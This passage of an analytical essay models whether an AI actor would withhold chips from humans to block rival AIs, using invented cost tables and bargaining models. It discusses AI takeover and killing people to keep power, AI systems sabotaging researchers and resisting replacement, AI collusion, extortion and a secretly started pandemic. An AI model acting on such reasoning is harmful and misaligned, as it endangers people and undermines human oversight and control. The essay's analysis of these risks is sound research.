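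Greenblatt thinks killing most people might help an AI keep power while it does not yet dominate completely and people are still at least a slight threat. But it could also be a mistake, because an AI might need human allies for a while. A commenter on Soares's post argued that an AI would at first find it more useful to keep human industry running than to replace it.

Greenblatt also thinks a small preference for keeping people alive could prevent most deaths from industrial expansion, but would do much less to protect people from an AI that still needed to kill them to win or keep power. Keeping people alive during the expansion would probably delay it by less than a month, and the AI systems would lose well under a billionth of their eventual resources. An AI that needed to kill people to win or keep power could lose everything by sparing them.

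### Whether AI systems would fear their successors

Two academic papers examine whether an AI would want more capable AI systems to exist. Both take the usual reasons for people to fear such systems and apply them to the AI.

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2017) presents a formal model of an economy in which strong agents can take everything from weaker ones. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can spend c(y) in resources to reach strength y, which lets it take the resources of everyone below that level.

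Suppose people hold 100 units in total, spread evenly from strength 0 to strength 1. If the AI builds strength y, it takes 100y units and uses up c(y), so it keeps 100y − c(y). If c(y) is 40y², each increase in strength gains the AI more units than it uses up, so the AI builds strength 1, takes all 100 units and keeps 60. If c(y) is 100y², it stops at strength one half, takes 50 units and keeps 25.

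Gans then assumes instead that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AI systems with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. This specialist would become stronger than the AI that switched it on, take that AI's resources and use them to gain more power. The first AI would then make no paperclips, so it would never switch the specialist on. It would still use research specialists, because they could not take anything from it.

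In this model, the AI stays too weak to seize anything and has to trade for what it wants. Gans admits that the result no longer holds if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals. He also concludes that an AI would probably find it as hard as a person would to give its specialist the right goal.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib makes a broader argument that does not rely on Gans's assumptions, which he considers open to dispute. He argues that an AI would struggle to pass its goals on to a better version of itself. He notes that words such as "fear" and "want" can be metaphors here, because the argument requires only that an AI act as though it has such states.

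An AI could easily copy the formula its developers used to reward it, but its goals may differ from what that formula rewards. Salib describes an AI trained to open chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers put the AI in a place with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. An AI that trains a successor with the same formula may therefore give it different goals from its own. The AI cannot copy its own goals directly either, because nobody yet knows how to locate them among a model's billions of numbers.

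Salib expects AI systems to recognise this danger before they can improve themselves, and to learn how to improve themselves before they can do it safely. He therefore predicts that, if the choice were up to the AI systems, progress would pause at roughly human-level ability.

He then suggests that a few such systems might work together to stop people from building better ones. They could corrupt researchers' data, put errors in their code, damage their hardware or produce misleading results. He says they might do this because a dangerous new AI could harm these systems as well as people, and because people usually stop running old models once they have better ones.

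The second reason makes the third premise much easier to accept, because the new AI would only have to be good enough for people to switch to it. It would not have to be hostile or even very powerful. But this reason applies only to AI systems that have goals they would pursue if left running and that people can still turn off.

An AI's fear of human-built rivals could also outlast its fear of self-improvement. If it learned how to give its successors its own goals, it could safely build better versions of itself, but it would still have reason to worry about an AI that people had built to serve human goals.

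So far, AI systems do not seem to resist building their successors. By Anthropic's account, Claude already leads some of the company's AI research. This is weak evidence against Salib's argument, because people supervised the work and current systems may have no lasting goals that a successor would threaten. The evidence would be stronger if systems that clearly had such goals, and could improve AI without supervision, still did the work willingly.

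Both papers make the AI's fear of rivals more plausible but give it less power to act on that fear. Gans's AI remains powerless because it fears what it might create. Salib's systems pause near human level, where people might detect their sabotage and turn them off. Soares describes an AI that could easily stop people, but it might also be too powerful for the next AI people build to endanger it.

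The third premise therefore matters most while an AI actor is strong enough to stop people from building rivals but still weak enough that it needs to. That period could be very short if AI progress is fast and has no nearby limit. It could last for years if progress is slow, or if several AI actors are so evenly matched that a new human-built one could tip the balance between them.

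## Whether denying inputs would be the cheapest method

An AI actor that can stop people from building a rival, and still has reason to fear one, has options besides withholding chips. It could sell the builders chips and monitor their use, hire the builders, destroy their facilities, or let them build and rely on its own development work to stay ahead.

An AI actor has the same five options. It can tolerate newcomers and keep improving, supply them with inputs while monitoring them, pay builders to stop or buy their companies, deny them an input, or use force against them or their equipment. If it chose denial, it would most likely deny them compute, which is easier to withhold than data or researchers.

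Soares compared killing people with guarding against them but gave no figures. The comparison below covers all five methods, but every number in it is invented and not based on any published estimate.

### Adding up the costs

Each method can have four costs for the AI actor. Enforcement is what the actor spends on carrying out the method, including any payments to builders. Forgone trade is the value of the dealings with people it gives up. Retaliation is the damage people do in response. The last cost is the remaining risk that a human-built rival takes the AI actor's position anyway, multiplied by the value of that position. If the position is worth 1,000 units, a 1% risk counts as a cost of 10 units.

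| Method | Enforcement | Trade forgone | Retaliation | Remaining risk × loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerate newcomers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% × 1,000 = 50 | 50 |
| Supply under monitoring | 8 | 0 | 2 | 1% × 1,000 = 10 | 20 |
| Pay or buy out builders | 15 | 0 | 0 | 2% × 1,000 = 20 | 35 |
| Deny inputs | 5 | 15 | 5 | 0.5% × 1,000 = 5 | 30 |
| Use force | 10 | 15 | 30 | 0.1% × 1,000 = 1 | 56 |

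In this example, the total burden on the AI actor is 30 under denial and 20 under monitored supply, because people who lose their chips stop trading with it and some of them strike back. Denial still needs less enforcement than any option except tolerance, because refusing a sale is easier than inspecting a data centre or fighting.

If trade with people were worth 3 units instead of 15, denial would cost 18 and become the cheapest method. The two methods would cost the same if trade were worth 5.

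Economists have a standard reason to think people would always have something to sell. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* illustrates it with two countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. Freedonia is faster at both, but if it trades 18 buns for 10 of Sylvania's hotdogs, it saves 1.2 hours and Sylvania saves 2. The essay points out that a sale also requires that the buyer can't get the same thing more cheaply elsewhere. An AI actor that can build another robot for less than a person's upkeep may gain very little from hiring the person. The theory makes it likely that trade with people is worth something, but it doesn't show how much.

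The result also depends on how well monitoring works. If monitored builders still had a 2% chance of producing a successful rival, monitored supply would cost 30, the same as denial. Soares and Christiano disagree about a closely related probability.

The AI actor's best option also depends on how much its position is worth. With the other figures in the example unchanged, tolerance is best if the position is worth less than 250 units, and monitored supply is best from there up to 3,000. Denial is best only between 3,000 and 7,500. Above that, the AI actor would do better to use force, because even a 0.5% risk of losing so much is too great.

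The high cost of force depends on people being able to resist. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily and in many ways. If that assumption held, enforcement might cost 1 unit and retaliation nothing, so force would cost 17 in total. Denial would still cost 25 without retaliation, because the AI actor would lose the same trade as it would by using force and face a higher remaining risk. An AI actor that didn't need to fear a fight would therefore have little reason to choose denial over force unless it cared about people for other reasons.

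### Where the comparison with business breaks down

The theory of foreclosure describes firms, and nobody has yet seen an AI actor foreclose anyone. We therefore have to infer how AI actors would differ from firms, and several of those differences change the costs in the table.

A firm that keeps out a rival wants higher prices or more sales. An AI actor would mainly want to keep its position, so it would gain less from merely raising a rival's costs. The quarry owner can profit from more expensive stone while the mason goes on building, but a rival AI that cost 40% more to build would threaten the AI actor's position just as much once it was built. Higher chip prices would help the AI actor only if they stopped the project or delayed it long enough to matter.

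The Chicago argument that an owner can take a newcomer's gain by charging more for the input is also weaker here. An AI actor that sold chips without monitoring would need at least 50 units to make up for the 5% risk of losing its position. Few human builders could pay that much in advance, and a builder that expected to win the AI actor's position might not keep a promise to share it.

Courts can also order a firm to supply a rival, as happened to Otter Tail. An AI actor that no government could control would face no such order, which makes denial more attractive to it. But courts protect incumbents too. The quarry owner can call the police if the mason takes his stone, and he can sue her if she breaks an exclusive contract. Without that protection, an AI actor would have to guard its own chips and enforce its own agreements, and the people it excluded might attack it because they could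 not sue.

For now, people and the companies they run own most of the chips, the factories that make them and the power stations that supply them. An AI actor would have to gain control of these before it could deny them to anyone or impose monitoring, so the extra cost applies to both methods. If control cost 20 units, monitored supply would cost 40 in total and denial 50. Buying out the builders takes only money, so it would still cost 35 and would become the cheapest method.

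If an AI actor had already bought chips and factories for other reasons, such as making money, it would not count their price as a cost of denial. How openly it had acquired them would also matter. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, expect a long period in which AI systems are neither powerless nor able to take over. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which could not conquer the world. They argue that people would notice and correct problems during this period. An AI-run company buying up chip factories would be one such problem, and a government could block the purchases.

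The quarry owner can refuse the mason without inconveniencing many other people, but the chips used to train AI models also run services that hospitals, banks and schools depend on. Cutting off the whole supply would hurt billions of people who weren't trying to build AI, and would give them a reason to support retaliation. An AI actor could refuse only AI developers, but other customers, such as hospitals, could resell their chips or rent them out. Leaks of this kind have already weakened American export controls. To prevent them, the AI actor would have to check what its customers did with their chips. Selective denial therefore requires much of the same monitoring as monitored supply, and enforcing it would cost more than the 5 units in the table.

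The threat of entry would also last longer, for as long as people existed. A quarry owner who outlasts one mason may not face another for years, but people could start a new AI project at any time. Paying builders to stop would work especially badly, because news of the payments would encourage others to start building.

A threat that never ends favours methods that have to work only once. Suppose the figures in the table are yearly costs, except that the AI actor pays the enforcement and retaliation costs of force only in the first year. Force then costs 40 at the start, plus 16 a year for lost trade and the remaining risk, while monitored supply costs 20 a year. After ten years, each has cost 200 and denial has cost 300. From then on, force is cheaper than monitored supply. If trade with people is worth at least 19 a year, however, force never becomes cheaper, so over a long period peace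 depends even more on the value of that trade.

### When one supplier can break the refusal

In the table, the AI actor is a single decision-maker. If there were many AI actors, any of them could supply the people the others refused.

Suppose ten AI actors each own a tenth of the chips and would each lose 100 units if a human-built AI succeeded. The chance of that is 0.5% while all ten refuse to sell, and 5% if one of them sells to human builders without monitoring. The seller's expected loss rises by 4.5 units, so it gains from any sale that earns more than that. The combined expected loss of the other nine rises by 40.5 units. A single AI actor that owned everything would bear the whole 45-unit increase, so it would refuse sales earning between 4.5 and 45 units, which one of the ten would accept.

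Once one of them has sold, the risk is 5% whatever the others do, so the others no longer have a reason to refuse and might as well compete for the business. An AI actor in second place might even sell at a loss, because a new human-built AI could weaken the leader.

The ten could agree to refuse sales and to punish any that broke the agreement. If a sale earned 10 units, the seller would be 5.5 units better off after allowing for its extra risk. If the others detected half of such sales, the penalty would have to exceed 11 units to deter them. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein suggests that AI systems could use cyberattacks to punish systems that did not comply, and could build up police forces paid for by a tax.

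But punishing a seller also takes resources, so each AI actor would rather leave it to the others. Standard Oil enforced the railroads' agreement. A group of AI actors would need a similar enforcer, or would have to be so alike that they all made the same choice without one.

In comments on an essay by Matthew Barnett, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that selfish and very capable AI systems could all gain by agreeing to wipe out humanity and take what people own, and that they would presumably manage to coordinate. Yet he also argues that AI systems with no built-in respect for norms would follow only rules that somebody enforced with hard power, and that the enforcers might break the rules themselves. This second argument makes the first less certain, because systems that could not trust one another to respect human property would also find it hard to trust one another to keep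 refusing profitable sales to humans.

### The case that AI actors would rather trade

Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, thinks AI systems with goals of their own would usually do better to work within the law. In *Shortform* posts, Barnett predicts that such systems would campaign for legal rights, get jobs and spend their wages on whatever they wanted, rather than try to overthrow human institutions. This could also benefit people, because both sides gain from specialising.

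*Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) makes the argument in more detail. Its example is an AI that only wants paperclips. If the AI were about as capable as a person, stealing or fighting would probably end with someone imprisoning it or switching it off, and it would get no paperclips. If the law let it own property, it could buy them.

Barnett argues that in the near future, an AI that harmed people would risk a severe backlash, because people will still control much of the physical world. Later, people will be less able to retaliate, but in his view eliminating a group also becomes less important as it weakens, because it is less of an obstacle. He compares people's position then to that of hunter-gatherers today, whom most people could easily harm but have no reason to, because they rarely get in the way.

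With the invented figures, if people became so weak that every risk in the table fell by three-quarters, tolerance and monitored supply would both cost 12.5 units. If the risks fell any further, tolerance would be the cheapest method unless the other methods had become cheaper too. At a risk of one in 10,000, tolerance would cost 0.1 units, and another method would be worth using only if it cost less.

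The argument for denial comes from the fear that people could build something far more powerful than themselves. Barnett's comparison leaves this out, because hunter-gatherers can't do that. A group of people might have almost no influence on the economy and still own enough chips to train a dangerous AI. Barnett's argument is strong only if an AI actor gains so large a lead that nothing such a group could build would seriously threaten it.

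Barnett also suggests that AI systems might protect weaker agents because each system will one day be obsolete itself. An ageing system could then have a reason to defend the savings of people and older AIs. But it would also have a reason to stop anyone from building the newer models that would make it obsolete, and denying builders inputs would be one way to do that.

The value of trade with people might matter less than the table implies. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview, Assadi says his case for peace does not assume that AI systems would want to hire people. In his view, people could live on income from what they own, and AI systems would leave that property alone because seizing it might damage capital markets in general.

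Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* draws a comparison with Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the law and take it, but if expropriation became normal, each would have to fear being next. Likewise, if a group of AI actors seized human property, each member would wonder whether the others would turn on it. If that distrust cost the group 10 units of business among its members, denial would cost 28 units even when trade with people was worth only 3, and monitored supply would again be cheaper.

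This argument gives more reason to expect that people would keep the chips they own than that they could buy new ones. An AI actor that seized a data centre would violate the owner's property rights, but one that bought a chip factory and refused to sell its output would be exercising its own. Such a refusal would give other AI actors no reason to fear for their property. Barnett's law-abiding AI systems could therefore keep people from building rivals, just as a firm that has never shared an input can usually refuse to share it today.

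They could also ask for laws that kept newcomers out. Barnett's 2024 post about *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that AI systems with legal rights would have a strong interest in keeping the legal system stable and predictable. It also raises the question of what laws should govern who may create new AI systems. An established AI actor would obviously prefer laws that restricted newcomers. A costly licence for training new models would raise rivals' costs in the way Scheffman and Higgins found most convincing, in which a firm uses the government against its competitors. People might support the same rule for safety reasons, which would make the AI actor's motive hard to detect.

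Byrnes objects to Barnett on broader grounds. He accepts that ruthless agents can cooperate when the incentives are right, but expects AI systems to look constantly for profitable ways to break the rules. He imagines an AI that could double its wealth if the people it worked with fell ill and died. It might secretly start a pandemic even with a 40% chance of getting caught. The two sides could in principle negotiate, but the people would be paying the AI not to kill them, and it could soon demand more.

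Barnett replied that the economy can grow, so people could still end up better off than if nobody had created AI systems, even if some extortion took place. He thought they might get something like a comfortable retirement, but acknowledged that he had not fully defended this view. People could be prosperous in this way and still be unable to build their own AI, because an AI actor could pay for their retirement while keeping the chips.

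### When a deal would hold

Salib and Goldstein (2026) are less confident than Barnett that people and AI systems would cooperate without new laws. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that each side's best strategy today would be to disable or destroy the other, even though conflict would hurt both. They propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, so that the two sides could make many small trades. If an attack would gain an AI actor 10 units once and trade would gain it 2 units a year, trading is better than attacking as long as the AI actor expects trade to last more than five years. Salib and Goldstein say there are many ways such rights could fail to prevent a catastrophic conflict.

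Goldstein's paper on war examines when the two sides could reach a settlement, using a model that political scientists developed for wars between countries. In the model, two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1, and if they fight, the winner gets whatever the war doesn't destroy. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the pot, fighting is worth 0.4 to each, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each more than 0.4. Such a split exists whenever the two sides agree about the odds, because war destroys something.

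In one possible deal over chips, people would accept monitoring and promise not to build a rival, and the AI actor would keep supplying them and leave them a share of the resources. Goldstein gives three reasons why settlements fail, and each could affect this one.

The two sides may disagree about who would win. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and the AI actor puts its chances at 80% while people put theirs at 60%, the AI actor expects 0.64 of the total from fighting and people expect 0.48. These add up to more than 1, so no peaceful split would give both sides as much as they expect from fighting. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common between people and AI systems because benchmark scores don't translate into chances of victory, there has been no earlier war between them to learn from, and both sides might bluff. He also thinks many people would be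 overconfident because they would always see an AI as just a tool.

A settlement can also fail because one side expects to become weaker. In Goldstein's account, the AI systems are usually gaining power, so he worries that people might attack before it is too late. When people are building a rival, the established AI actor expects to lose power instead.

Suppose the two sides divide a new pot worth 1 every year for ten years, and a war would destroy 20% of each pot and leave the rest to the winner. If the AI actor has a 50% chance of winning now, fighting now is worth 0.4 a year to it, or 4 in total. It expects a new human-built AI to cut its chances to 10% next year. People could then get 0.72 a year by fighting, so they would never leave the AI actor more than 0.28 a year. Even if people gave it the whole pot in the first year, it would receive at most 3.52 over the ten years. It would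 do better to fight at once, although war would leave less for the two sides together.

Monitoring could prevent this by limiting how much power the AI actor loses. In the example, a peaceful division is possible as long as the AI actor's chances of winning stay above about 17%. Chip inspections would then be meant to assure the AI actor that its bargain next year would not be much worse than this year's.

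Compromise over chips is difficult because access to them is itself a source of power. Goldstein compares this kind of dispute to the one over the Golan Heights, where the two sides could not easily compromise because whoever held the high ground gained a military advantage. He applies the point to whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether people may switch them off. It also applies to human access to compute, because every chip the AI actor conceded would make people better able to demand more. An AI actor might then deny people this input by force, attacking a large data centre much as Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

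Goldstein's remaining reason is that enemies need an obvious point at which to stop escalating. Countries have limited their wars by respecting coastlines and borders, or by not using nuclear weapons. These limits work partly because each side has something similar to lose, such as its own cities and civilians. AI systems may have neither, so Goldstein suggests giving them some territory or publishing a list that matches each human city to a computing centre.

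A limit on the number of chips people may use would be easier to find, since both sides can count chips. But the same limit would let people do more as training methods improved. If those methods become three times as efficient each year, as one estimate for language models suggests, then after two years people could do with a given number of chips what would have taken nine times as many at the start. The AI actor would have a reason to ask for a lower limit each year, and people would have to decide each time whether to agree.
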